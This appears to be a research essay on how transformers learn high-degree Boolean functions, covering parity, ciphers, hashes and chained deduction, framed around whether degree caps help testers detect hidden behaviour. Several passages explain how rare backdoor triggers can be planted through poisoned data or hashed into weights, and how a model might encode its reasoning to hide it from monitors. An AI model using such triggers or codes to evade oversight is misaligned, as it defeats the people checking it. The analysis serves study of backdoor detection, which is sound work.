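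An attacker who can only add training data may not face this difficulty either. A rare trigger almost never appears in random inputs, so the model has almost no examples to learn it from. But if the attacker puts the trigger into 1% of the examples and gives those examples the target label, each bit of the trigger correlates with that label on its own. The model can then learn the trigger from degree-1 signals, even though exact matching has the highest possible degree.

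Because testers can choose the inputs, they can find an inserted parity by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the output changes. With 100 bits, they can identify any secret subset in 101 runs, one for the starting input and one for each flip. This doesn't work for a rare trigger, because flipping one bit of an ordinary input almost never activates it.

The learning bound also does not limit what a trained model can work out from its prompt. An undergraduate who knows linear algebra can solve a noise-free parity problem by Gaussian elimination, and a language model that has learned linear algebra from textbooks may be able to do the same with examples in its prompt, especially if it can write out intermediate steps. The model learned the method with the help of many easier problems in its training, so it never had to discover the secret subset from parity labels by gradient descent.

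## Why transformers rarely learn functions that depend on every input

Only one parity uses all n bits, so the statistical-query bound in the previous section does not imply that it is hard to learn. In 1986, Rumelhart and colleagues showed that small fully connected networks could learn it. Transformers can also learn it for short inputs, but they usually fail once inputs reach about 40 bits. This seems to be because of how transformers combine their inputs.

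### A solution that training does not find

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, designed a transformer by hand that computes parity for strings of any length. It works in three steps:

1. An attention head gives every position equal weight. This yields k/n, where k is the number of 1s and n is the number of positions.
2. Each position i compares k/n with i/n, and only position k marks itself.
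3. One head in the next layer favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The difference between them reveals whether k is odd or even.

The network gave the right answer on every test string, at lengths up to 1,000, but its confidence fell as the strings got longer. On a string of 999 bits, the final score is at most two millionths, so the network gives the right answer a probability of only about 50.00005%.

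Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, can restore the confidence. It subtracts the mean from the numbers the network holds at one position, then divides by their standard deviation. If the numbers are nearly equal, the division greatly magnifies their differences. Practical software adds a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero. Chiang and Cholak proved that with ε = 0, a transformer can compute parity at every input length with as much confidence as we like.

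A transformer can therefore represent parity, but Chiang and Cholak could not train one to compute it. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that transformers fail to fit even their training examples of parity. This suggests that the optimiser cannot find a solution, rather than finding one that works only on the training data. They also compared seven theories of what transformers can do, and found that predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy. Many predictions that a task would be easy rest on hand-built networks like the one for parity, which training may never find.

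### Why the solution is fragile

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains the failure by linking a network's sensitivity to its input with its sensitivity to changes in its own weights. The argument starts with attention, which takes weighted averages. If a head averages 1,000 bits equally, flipping one bit from -1 to +1 moves the average by only 0.002. A head can concentrate on a few positions instead, but parity depends on all of them. In a transformer with fixed weights and no layer normalisation, flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by an amount at most proportional to 1/n, where n is the input length.

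To compute parity, the network has to magnify this tiny effect until it reverses the answer. This takes either large weights or large normalisation factors (the amounts by which layer normalisation multiplies its input). Hahn and Rofin prove that if the weights stay bounded, the average square of the combined factor must grow at least as fast as average sensitivity divided by √n, ignoring logarithmic factors. For parity, that means growth of about √n. Majority and the function that outputs the first bit need no such growth.

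Large scaling factors in layer normalisation make the network sensitive to small changes in its weights. Suppose a position holds two numbers, s and -s, where s is 0.001 if the parity is +1 and -0.001 if it is -1. Layer normalisation turns these into (1, -1) or (-1, 1), which clearly distinguishes the two parities. Now suppose a small change in the weights adds 0.01 to the first number. The two possible pairs become (0.011, -0.001) and (0.009, 0.001), and layer normalisation turns both into (1, -1), so the answer no longer depends on the input.

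Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility by sharpness. They move all the weights a small distance in a random direction and calculate the average squared change in the output. For a transformer with outputs of +1 and -1, they prove that

sharpness ≥ average sensitivity / n - a term that shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider.

This holds in the limit of long inputs, no matter how small the change in the weights. If the outputs can take any value between -1 and 1, the main term is half as large.

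For parity, the main term is 1, the squared error of a network that always outputs 0. This is because, after a random change in the weights, the normalisation factors are almost certainly moderate, so the new network's average sensitivity grows more slowly than n. If the network's Fourier coefficient on the product of all n bits is c, that product contributes c²n to the average sensitivity. So c must approach zero as n grows, and the new network has almost no correlation with parity.

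The table compares functions of 101 bits. Its last column counts the inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. These inputs matter for a later result.

| Function | Average sensitivity | Average sensitivity / n | Inputs that no single flip affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 101 | 1 | None |
| Majority | 8.0 | 0.08 | 84% |
| First bit | 1 | 0.01 | None |
| Matching a fixed string | 8 × 10^-29 | 8 × 10^-31 | All but 102 strings |

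Majority's average sensitivity is of order √n, so its ratio to n falls towards zero as n grows. The ratio for the first bit is 1/n, which falls faster. The theorem therefore predicts no unavoidable fragility for either function.

Experiments on short inputs support this. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits and kept only the successful runs. Sharpness rose steadily with input length for parity, but it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. In runs on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero, as we would expect if training had found a narrow solution. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on these results and argues that high-degree functions also require more sharply curved responses inside the network. For example, a network that computes parity by counting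 the 1s must reverse its answer each time the count goes up by one.

The theorem assumes uniformly random bits, a single output and a network whose width is more than 12 times its number of layers, as is usual. It covers encoders, in which every position can read the whole input, but most language models are decoders, in which each position reads only earlier ones. The theorem describes the solutions rather than how training reaches them, so it does not prove that gradient descent must fail. It also applies only to a single pass, and the fragility disappears when a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit.

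### Recurrent networks find parity easier

Gradient descent can learn sensitive functions in other architectures. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with recurrent networks, mainly LSTMs, which read the input in order and update a memory at each step. When both were trained on 30,000 strings of 40 bits, LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits across a range of settings, while transformers had difficulty fitting it.

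The result was reversed when the label was the parity of only 4 of the 40 bits. Transformers learned the rule and predicted the labels of new strings well, even when 5% to 20% of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs memorised the training data but did little better than chance on new strings. At 20 bits, both architectures learned both tasks.

A plausible reason is how each network processes its input. An LSTM can compute full parity by storing one bit and flipping it whenever it reads a 1. For the parity of four scattered bits, it must also track which positions count. A transformer can attend directly to four positions but cannot give much attention to all forty at once.

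The bias also appears before training. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew weights at random from a wide range and estimated each network's sensitivity, meaning how often flipping a random input bit changed its output. Transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions with very low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights that developers normally use, both had low sensitivity and the gap narrowed, though transformers' sensitivity was still lower.

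They then trained both architectures to memorise random labels for 1,000 strings of 40 bits. Both fitted every label, and sensitivity rose in both during training, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity. Since the data were the same, this difference must come from the architecture or its training settings.

But LSTMs also struggle to learn some sensitive functions. As the section on human learning described, they barely improved on chance when researchers trained them on random high-degree functions, which have no simple step-by-step rule like the one for parity. The architectural bias is therefore clearest for full parity, while both kinds of network can fail to learn other high-degree functions.

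Bhattamishra and colleagues also report exceptions to the pattern. Transformers did not consistently end up less sensitive than LSTMs on two film-review datasets, and the two did about equally well on sparse tasks with inputs of varying length. The low-sensitivity bias may help explain why transformers work well in practice, but their ability to connect distant words and train efficiently could matter more.

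### How the bias fills in missing data

When training examples don't fully determine a function, transformers tend to learn a less sensitive function that fits them. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on the values of random 10-bit functions at 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The functions the transformers learned had lower average sensitivity than the originals, especially when there were fewer training examples. New transformers trained on these learned functions also had lower sharpness than those trained on the originals.

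This bias toward low-degree functions can produce wrong answers on inputs missing from the training data. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and at least one of the two bits is +1 in every training example. The degree-1 function x₁ + x₂ - 1 fits all these examples, but if both bits are -1, it gives -3 instead of +1. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, use this target to show the limits of the bias. Earlier experiments had found that transformers prefer the lower-degree solution when the inputs are bits, but Pushkin and colleagues found that transformers sometimes learn a higher-degree one when the inputs can take more than two integer values.

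The bias can also make a learnable function harder to learn. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies training data in which noise flips some of the input bits but the labels still come from the clean inputs. For most random functions of a few bits, the best prediction from the noisy inputs is less sensitive than the true function. A transformer trained to reduce its error on these examples tends to learn that simpler prediction, even when the data contain enough information to recover the true function. This is a problem for developers who want exact rules from imperfect data, and a stricter cap on sensitivity would not solve it.

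### Most weights leave some inputs insensitive

Average sensitivity does not measure how sensitivity is spread across inputs. Parity has sensitivity n on every string, whereas majority has high sensitivity when the votes are nearly tied and none elsewhere. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study the whole distribution and ask for how many inputs no single bit flip changes a transformer's answer.

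They choose all the weights at random from a bounded region and keep them fixed as the input grows. With ε = 0, they prove that, with probability 1, the transformer has at least N^((D-1)/(2L) - 5) such inputs at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the number of values the network holds at each position and L is the number of layers. The weights that compute a function with fewer such inputs at long lengths therefore form a set of measure zero, meaning it has no volume, just as a line has no area.

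The proof again depends on the normalisation factors. For a factor to be very large, the D values at a position must be almost equal. This requires D - 1 independent differences to be close to zero at once, which rarely happens with random weights. On a typical string, the factors are too small to make up for the dilution in attention, so flipping a bit moves the score by less than the margin that separates yes from no.

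The skewed distribution is notable because most Boolean functions have few insensitive inputs. A uniformly random function of N bits has about one on average, and about a 37% chance of having none. Kövér and colleagues also tested randomly initialised transformers on 100-bit strings and found that most strings had sensitivity at or near zero. After training, the transformers learned majority and the first bit perfectly at this length but failed to learn parity.

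Kövér and colleagues call functions without insensitive inputs "provably unlearnable", but the theorem covers randomly chosen weights, and training does not choose weights at random. They argue that the starting distribution strongly constrains what training can reach, citing work that links the two, but acknowledge that this link is approximate. A set of measure zero can also matter in practice. A computer stores each weight with limited precision, so the set of networks it can store is finite and therefore has measure zero.

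The guarantee may also apply only to long inputs. For a transformer with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 values per position, the formula gives at least about N^59 insensitive inputs. But there are only 2^N strings of N bits, which is fewer than N^59 until N reaches about 535. The guarantee cannot begin before that length, and it may begin much later.

For ε > 0, as in ordinary software, Kövér and colleagues prove the stronger result that no transformer with fixed weights can keep a clear margin on any non-constant function once the inputs are long enough. This includes majority, which transformers learn well in practice, so the relevant lengths must often be far beyond those in experiments. With ε = 0.00001 and six layers, for example, the proof allows a combined normalisation factor of about 10^15, which is enough to overcome dilution at any practical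 length.

### The puzzle of the first bit

The function that outputs the first bit has average sensitivity 1, and Hahn and Rofin's theorem does not rule out transformers learning it. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learned functions of a single bit almost perfectly on strings of up to 700 bits, even with noisy labels. Yet flipping the first bit changes the answer on every string, so the function has no insensitive inputs. Kövér and colleagues therefore rule it out for long inputs, along with every sparse parity.

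These results are compatible because only the experiments let the weights change with length. In them, researchers train a new transformer for each length, whereas Kövér and colleagues fix the weights and let the length grow without limit.

Chiang and Cholak's hand-built network for the first bit shows what goes wrong. An attention head gives the first position a score of c and every other position a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the score, so among n positions the first one receives a weight of

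e^c / (e^c + n - 1).

With c = 10, this is about 96% for 1,000 positions but 2% for a million. A network that works at one length can therefore fail at a much greater one. Chiang and Cholak saw this when they trained transformers on short strings and tested them on longer ones. Multiplying the attention scores by log n fixed the problem, because the scores then rise with the number of positions.

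The same remedy does not work for parity, because stronger attention helps a network find one position among many, and parity requires it to use them all. Hahn and Rofin show that their bound still applies if the attention scores in the first layer grow with log n.

### What the bias means for hidden behaviour

Like the learning bounds in the previous section, these results suggest that today's systems would lose little if they could not compute functions of high average sensitivity in a single pass. However, the evidence comes mainly from small networks trained on random bits, and Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers.

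Even a strong bias in training would not give a tester the guarantee that an exact cap gives, because it makes some functions more likely to be learned without ruling out the rest.

More importantly, a rare trigger barely changes average sensitivity, as with the AND function. Adding a trigger on one 40-bit string changes Hahn and Rofin's lower bound on sharpness by less than two parts in a trillion. Nearly all insensitive inputs also stay insensitive, so a function such as majority would still have far more of them than Kövér and colleagues' theorem requires.

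Transformers are well suited to exact matching. Suppose one layer compares each bit with the corresponding bit of a trigger, and a head in the next layer gives mismatches a score of 10 and matches a score of 0. By the formula above, a single mismatch among 1,000 positions receives 96% of the attention. If there is no mismatch, all the attention goes to matches. Correcting the last wrong bit therefore changes the head's output sharply, without any large normalisation factor.

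This does not contradict Hahn and Rofin, because their bound on the effect of strong attention holds for nearly all inputs rather than every input. On a random string, about half the bits disagree with the trigger, and flipping one of them to match barely changes the average. A single bit matters only on the trigger itself and on strings that differ from it by one bit.

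## Cryptographic functions: what they demand and whether a mind needs them

Exact matching needs high degree only if a polynomial must be right on every input, because a polynomial that always answers "no" is right on almost all of them. Low-degree approximations like this don't work for ciphers and hashes, which are useful only if their outputs look random. A function with even a small low-degree part doesn't look random to someone who tests for that part.

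### Why ciphers have no low-degree approximation

A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and no efficient algorithm can tell it from a truly random function, even if the algorithm can choose inputs and see the outputs. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but cryptographers rely on AES, a widely used cipher, to behave like one.

Suppose that, for a fixed key, one output bit of AES had most of its Fourier weight at degree d or below. An attacker could then learn to predict it with a method that Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Noam Nisan published in 1989:

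1. Collect the output bit for many random inputs.
2. For every product of at most d input bits, average the output times the product. This estimates the product's Fourier coefficient.
3. Add up the products, weighted by these estimates, and use the sign of the total as the prediction.
4. Check the predictions on fresh inputs.

If there are N products and m examples, the squared errors in the estimates add up to at most about N/m. On average, the share of inputs predicted wrongly is at most N/m plus the share of the weight above degree d. An AES input has 128 bits, so for d = 3 there are 349,633 products. If 95% of the weight lay at degree 3 or below, 35 million examples would be enough to predict the bit on about 94% of fresh inputs. Nobody can predict a random function on fresh inputs more than half the time, so the attacker would know that this function is not random.

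For fixed d, the number of products grows roughly as n^d, and the number of examples grows with it. The attack therefore takes much more computation at higher degrees, but a cipher has to resist attacks that need a lot of computation too. Suppose only 1% of the weight lay at degree 10 or below. There are about 2.5 × 10^14 products of up to ten bits, and estimating their coefficients well enough would take about 2^102 multiplications. No computer can do that many, but it is far less work than trying all 2^128 keys, so cryptographers would consider AES broken.

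If AES is as strong as its designers intended, it has almost no low-degree weight. A random function of 128 bits has nearly all its weight near degree 64, and only about 7 parts in 10^25 at degree 10 or below. Its average sensitivity is about 64, because flipping any one of the 128 input bits changes the output half the time. Cipher designers aim for this property and call it the avalanche effect. Adding the key as an input doesn't lower the required degree, because fixing some of a polynomial's inputs can never raise its degree.

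A hash has no key, so the definition doesn't apply to it directly. But designers want its output to look random as well, and anyone can run the same learning method on it.

Nearly all random strings are invalid signatures, so always answering "no" does well on uniform inputs, as it does for matching. A useful signature check has to tell genuine signatures from forgeries, so a fairer test contains equal numbers of both. In the simplest scheme, the sender and receiver share a key, and the sender attaches a tag to each message by applying a pseudorandom function with that key. If a low-degree polynomial could tell these tags from random ones better than chance, an attacker could fit it to examples and use it to tell the pseudorandom function from a random one. Public-key signature schemes usually hash the message first, so checking a signature includes computing a hash.

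Linial, Mansour and Nisan used their method to show that some circuits are too simple for cryptography. A circuit of reasonable size, built from AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers, has nearly all its weight at degrees up to a power of log n, so an attacker can learn it in only slightly more than polynomial time. Ciphers get their strength by repeating a simple scrambling round many times. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) report in *CryptanalysisBench* that the best known attacks on AES, which has ten rounds, take about 2^16 steps when it is cut to five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^100 for seven.

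Some sequences look random to a person but have structure that a network can learn. A linear congruential generator multiplies the last number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a modulus. If the modulus is a power of two, the last bit repeats after at most two steps, the last two bits after at most four, and so on. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) trained transformers that could predict such sequences for moduli up to 2^32. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) did the same for generators that also scramble their output. With 16 bits of internal state, accuracy was close to 100% after 128 numbers. Training can start with the short cycles because they are easy to learn, much like the low-degree terms of a staircase, but a good cipher has no such easy part.

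### Simple outputs that are hard to analyse together

The argument so far concerns a single output bit. A system with many outputs can be hard to analyse even if every one of them has low degree. Oded Goldreich proposed a generator of this kind, which stretches n secret random bits into a longer string. A public wiring diagram assigns five secret bits to each output bit. In the version that Bogdanov and colleagues use, the output in 0/1 notation is

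x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄x₅,

where ⊕ is addition with 1 + 1 = 0. In ±1 notation this has degree 5, with a quarter of its weight at degree 3, half at degree 4 and a quarter at degree 5. A tester who could see the secret bits would find each output easy to learn.

But the attacker sees only the outputs and the wiring. Bogdanov and colleagues conjecture that if the wiring is random and there are n^(1.5-δ) outputs, for some fixed positive δ, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell the output from random bits. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.25, the generator would produce 100,000 bits.

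The best known attack searches for a set of outputs in which every secret bit from the x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ parts occurs exactly twice. Adding these outputs cancels those bits and leaves a sum of products like x₄x₅. Each product is 0 three-quarters of the time, so the sum is 0 slightly more often than 1. For ℓ outputs, the bias is only 2^-ℓ, so the attacker needs many such sets. In the example, each set contains on the order of 100 outputs, and finding the sets takes time roughly equal to 100,000 raised to a power of that order. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that tests combining far fewer outputs have almost no advantage. This is good evidence of security but not proof, because low-degree tests can miss algebraic attacks, as they can with noisy data.

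They also turn the generator into a public-key encryption scheme. The sender publishes an output of the generator to send a 0 and a random string to send a 1. The receiver has secretly planted many small cancelling sets of outputs in the generator's wiring, and decrypts by checking whether most of these sets add up to 0. With a million secret bits, each set would contain about seven outputs. If the scheme is secure, someone can encrypt with functions of degree 5 and decrypt by adding up terms of degree 7. So a cap on degree would rule out AES but might not rule out all cryptography.

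A cap on the degree of each output bit therefore protects a tester less than it seems to. The 2^-d guarantee still applies to each bit, but a harmful output may be a whole string, such as a command that another program will execute. An attacker could choose a secret input, run Goldreich's generator on it and make the resulting string the command. The system would then issue the command on essentially one input, although every bit of its output has degree 5.

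This can happen even at degree 1, because a system that copies its input produces any given command on only one input. But then a tester who knows the command also knows the trigger. With Goldreich's generator, if the conjecture is right, a tester who knows both the wiring and the command could not feasibly find the trigger, or even tell whether one exists. A language model that writes long answers also has many outputs, so capping the degree of each output would not by itself make the whole answer easy to analyse.

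### What language models can do with hashes and ciphers

The most direct test of whether a language model can compute a hash used MD5, which scrambles four 32-bit numbers in 64 rounds and is no longer secure for most purposes. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b hash short strings it was unlikely to have memorised. Ordinary software did the arithmetic for each operation, and the model had to request 196 operations in the right order and copy the four numbers correctly from one to the next.

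On the provider where the model worked best, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a hash got every bit right. That 62% success rate over 196 steps corresponds to about 99.75% accuracy per step. Another 71 runs produced no hash, although the researchers had stopped some of those during development. The model almost always failed when the researchers removed its earlier reasoning from its context. In a harder version, separate copies of the model also did the arithmetic, with a majority vote among three attempts at each operation. Pai and Xian report that the models could compute a complete hash this way.

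Models do much worse if they have to answer immediately. Morales, Pastrana and Tapiador (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for IoC Recovery under Adversarial Code Obfuscation*, hid an internet address in 336 JavaScript programs and asked five models, mostly from 2024, to find it and reply in a fixed format that left no room for working. Four of the models found nearly every address when the researchers renamed variables, complicated the code or wrote the address in Base64, a common way of storing data as text. But when the researchers encrypted the address, all five models failed almost every time, even though the program contained the key.

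The models failed on XOR encryption as badly as on AES, so their failure on AES is weak evidence that high degree is the obstacle. XOR flips each bit of the text wherever the key has a 1, so each decrypted bit has degree 2 in the ciphertext and the key. Decoding Base64 also needs only low degree, and the models could do it. Familiarity seems to explain the difference, because Base64 is common in their training data.

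Tests with classical ciphers support this. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) gave 18 models three examples of a cipher and asked them to decrypt a new text. Its 2,358 problems use nine ciphers, most of them simple letter substitutions or rearrangements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, decrypting 45% of texts exactly, and OpenAI's o1 scored 41%. No model scored above 7.25% on the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount that depends on a repeating keyword. Yet once the key is known, each decrypted letter depends on only one ciphertext letter.

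These models are old, and exact computation has improved since. In the informal test *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 multiplication questions correctly in June 2026, including products of two nine-digit numbers. But when *Rashid* (2026) asked GPT-5.1, a fairly recent model, to undo an unknown letter substitution in an unnamed language, the model's answers were close to random. That task requires searching through possible substitutions, which is hard even though applying the right one is easy.

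Some evidence suggests that models can work with enciphered text without writing out a translation. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) replaced words in ordinary tasks according to a hidden rule. On four datasets, six models did slightly but consistently better when the rule was reversible than when it was not, and the paper also reports signs that models decoded the words internally. But *Rashid* cites earlier work in which models could not reason consistently in simple shift ciphers even when they knew the rule. One safety concern is that a model might use a code to hide its reasoning from the people monitoring it. A degree cap would not prevent this, because a simple substitution code has degree 1 in letters.

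Strong ciphers leave almost nothing in the encrypted bytes for a model to use. Ibrahim and Salama (2026), in *ACTS*, asked models which of seven kinds of encryption had produced a file. The models were right 72% of the time when they had the file's name and other descriptive information, and 31% of the time without it, compared with 14% by chance. A conventional classifier trained on measured properties of the bytes scored 69%, but it relied mostly on clues such as file size. Removing the statistics that measured how random the bytes looked did not lower its accuracy.

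### Whether the learned component needs to compute them

Security work is the best case for wanting a model to compute ciphers internally, though analysing a cipher is a different task from computing one. Fluri and colleagues tested five models on 49 cryptographic schemes with known practical attacks, including ciphers, hashes and signature schemes. The models could read the source code and write and run programs, and they broke between 32 and 42 of the schemes. In most failures, they found the weakness but ran out of time before producing a working program.

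Two of the models also found what seems to be a new attack on SpoC, a former candidate for a US encryption standard. They noticed that SpoC skips its first scrambling step when the message is empty, which lets an attacker recover the key after two requests. In such an attack, the model finds the flaw in the design and a program does the calculations. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) also gave models a computer for the attack problems in their *AICrypto* benchmark, because language models are poor at arithmetic with very large numbers.

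AI agents that deal with each other may also need to verify commitments. Suppose two agents want to bid without either seeing the other's offer first. Each publishes the hash of its bid joined to a random string, and later reveals the bid and the string so that the other can recompute the hash. A single wrong bit would make an honest bidder look like a cheat, so an approximate hash is useless. But an agent can call a cryptographic library instead of computing the hash in its own network. An agent that distrusts other computers could run the library on the machine that runs its own weights, since it has to trust that machine anyway.

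There is no evidence from people that thinking requires computing cryptographic functions, since nobody computes a modern hash in their head. Computing hashes would also hardly improve a model's predictions of text, because a web page that lists a file's hash rarely contains the file. And if the key is secret, no efficient training method can teach a network to predict a pseudorandom function from examples. A network that succeeded could be used to distinguish the function from a random one, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do.

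A programmer can still build a known hash into a network by hand. The *jane street puzzle blog* describes a network whose weights compute the MD5 hash of a phrase and compare it with a stored 128-bit value. The network responds only to the right phrase, "bitter lesson". Reading every weight would not reveal this rare trigger, because the weights contain only the phrase's hash. If the phrase were long and random, finding it would be infeasible. As with other rare triggers, an exact degree cap would rule out such a network, but an average-case cap would allow it.

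For cryptographic tasks, the argument that a cap reduces capability fails at its third premise, that the learned component must do the computation itself in one pass. The first premise holds because a competitive system must be able to encrypt data and check signatures. The second holds for the ciphers and hashes in common use, and more firmly than for any task considered so far. But even Pai and Xian's model needed 196 steps to compute one MD5 hash, and there is little benefit in having a model compute unreliably in one pass what a software library computes exactly.

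## Long chains of deduction and how degree grows when steps are composed

A cipher reaches high degree by repeating a simple round many times. Long deductions also consist of simple steps, each using earlier results. Even if every step has low degree, the conclusion can have very high degree in the original facts, because degree multiplies when the output of one function becomes the input of another.

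### Why degree multiplies

In a tree of two-bit parities, the degree doubles with each layer. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₃x₄, and the second computes y₁y₂. Every step has degree 2, but the result is x₁x₂x₃x₄, which has degree 4. Ten layers of pairwise products reach degree 1,024.

Degrees multiply when any yes-or-no functions are composed on separate inputs. Suppose *f* has degree *a*, and each of its inputs is a function of degree *b* on its own bits. If we take a product of *a* inputs from *f*'s expansion and replace each input with its own expansion, the result includes a product of *ab* bits. This product can't cancel, because its bits come from *a* separate inner functions and no other term of *f* contains all of them. The degree is therefore exactly *ab*. *Separations between Combinatorial Measures for Transitive Functions* (2021) lists the rule, up to a constant factor,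 as folklore. Pednekar and Podder (2026), in *A General Composition Theorem for Approximate Degree*, report a proof that approximate degree also multiplies up to a constant factor.

When inputs are ±1, the product of two degree-2 terms has degree 4 only if the terms share no inputs. If the first layer computes x₁x₂ and x₂x₃, their product is x₁x₃, which has degree 2, because x₂² = 1.

Limiting each layer of a system to degree 2 therefore does not ensure that the whole system is low-degree. A cap of degree 20 on the whole system allows only four layers of pairwise products on separate inputs.

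### Depth without much high-degree weight

Repeated majority also gains degree at every level, but its weight shifts to higher degrees much more slowly. Suppose we split nine bits into three groups of three and output the majority of the three group majorities. *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (2018) derives the expansion by substituting the formula for three-bit majority into itself, and notes that no terms cancel. The degree is 9, but 86% of the weight lies at degree 3 or below and only 1/256 lies at degree 9. Each extra level triples the degree but multiplies the average degree by only 3/2.

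| Levels | Degree of repeated two-bit parity | Degree of repeated three-bit majority | Average degree of that majority | Its weight at degree 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 2.25 | 56% |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 3.4 | 42% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 58 | 6% |

Repeated majority also tolerates noise well over a few levels. If each of 27 random bits flips independently with probability 5%, the three-level majority has a correlation of 0.73 with its original value, compared with only 0.06 for the parity of the same bits.

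More levels or larger groups make the function more sensitive to changes in its inputs. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) analyses elections in which a majority of voters decides each state and a majority of states decides the winner. If very many people vote at random, its formula implies that miscounting 1% of votes changes the winner about 16% of the time, compared with 6% for a single national majority vote.

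### Two chains of twenty steps

Deductions differ in the same way. Suppose a conclusion holds exactly when all 20 links in an argument hold, which makes it an AND of 20 bits, with degree 20. If the links hold independently, each with probability 96.6%, the conclusion holds half the time. The best degree-1 polynomial explains 71% of the variance in whether the conclusion holds, and the best degree-2 polynomial explains 94%. Low-degree terms explain most of the variance because one broken link is enough to make the conclusion fail.

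Suppose a ball starts under one of two cups, and 20 random bits say whether to swap the cups at each step. The ball's final position is the parity of all 20 bits, so polynomials of degree 19 or less explain none of the variance. Tracing a computer program can be like this, because each instruction changes a state that the next instruction uses.

### Globality degree

Fourier degree is awkward for studying written deductions because the inputs are tokens instead of bits and the facts in an argument are rarely independent. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called globality degree that avoids both problems. A task's globality degree is the smallest number of input positions whose tokens, together with the counts of all tokens in the input, carry usable information about the answer. The information is usable if the mutual information,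 which measures how much knowing these tokens and counts reduces uncertainty about the answer, shrinks no faster than a fixed power of 1/n as the input length n grows.

Globality degree works for any set of tokens and any distribution of inputs, and it detects every kind of statistical dependence, not only correlation with a product of bits. For the parity of k random bits among n, with k at most n/2, the globality degree is k, the same as the Fourier degree. But the 20-link argument has Fourier degree 20 and globality degree 1, because one link is informative by itself. Globality therefore indicates whether a learner can get started on a task, not what degree an exact answer requires.

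Abbe and colleagues include the token counts because a transformer that ignores positions still has access to them. The counts alone determine the parity of all n bits, so this task has low globality. Abbe and colleagues expect that some transformer could learn it with a suitable setup, but ordinary training usually fails at about 40 bits, as the section on transformers described. Low globality therefore doesn't guarantee that a standard training run will succeed.

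### One long cycle or two short ones

In the cycle task, statements are connected by arrows that stand for implications, such as "a implies b". The task is to determine whether one statement follows from another. In half of the examples, 2n statements form a single cycle and the two statements in the question are n steps apart, so the answer is yes. In the other half, the statements form two separate cycles of length n, with one of the two statements in each, so the answer is no.

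Every statement has one arrow in and one arrow out in both cases, so counting arrows does not help. Any n - 1 arrows also look the same in both cases, because a short cycle with one arrow missing is an open path. The globality degree is therefore at least n. A set of n arrows distinguishes the two cases only if it forms a complete short cycle or an unbroken path. A random choice of n of the 2n arrows does so about once in 430 tries for n = 7 and about once in 6.6 billion for n = 20.

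Abbe and colleagues trained transformers with about 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, using 512 new examples at each iteration. The smallest model failed for n = 7 and above within 100,000 iterations, or about 51 million examples, although a person could solve the n = 7 problem by following seven arrows. The amount of training the larger models needed also rose steeply with n.

When trained on a mixture of sizes from 2 to 7, the small model began to beat chance at n = 7 within 30,000 iterations. The small cycles have low globality and, like the lower terms of a staircase, seem to help the model learn a method it can extend. Training the model to write out the path step by step made the task easier still.

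### What is conjectured and what is proved

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer can efficiently learn to beat chance on a task if and only if the task's globality degree stays constant as the input grows. The conjecture covers polynomial-size transformers with randomly initialized weights and position codes, and it excludes input distributions in which a few features would reveal the answer.

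They prove one direction for a variant of the cycle task in which three strands pass through n stages, are shuffled at each one, and then join back to their starting points. The model must classify the result, which is either one long cycle or three short ones. Training that follows the exact average gradient with limited precision cannot do meaningfully better than chance in a polynomial number of steps.

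The proof relies on the fact that shuffles of three strands give different results in different orders. Because the position codes are random, a transformer that could learn this task could equally well learn a version with the stages in a different order. Reordering the stages makes the answers almost uncorrelated across versions. As with sparse parities, the gradient therefore carries almost no information, and training goes almost exactly as it would on random labels.

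The rest of the conjecture is unproved, including the claim that low globality is enough for learning. The theorem also assumes that every position can read the whole input, whereas in the experiments each position could read only earlier ones, and the models learned their position codes. Abbe and colleagues note that these differences could let a transformer learn some tasks of higher globality.

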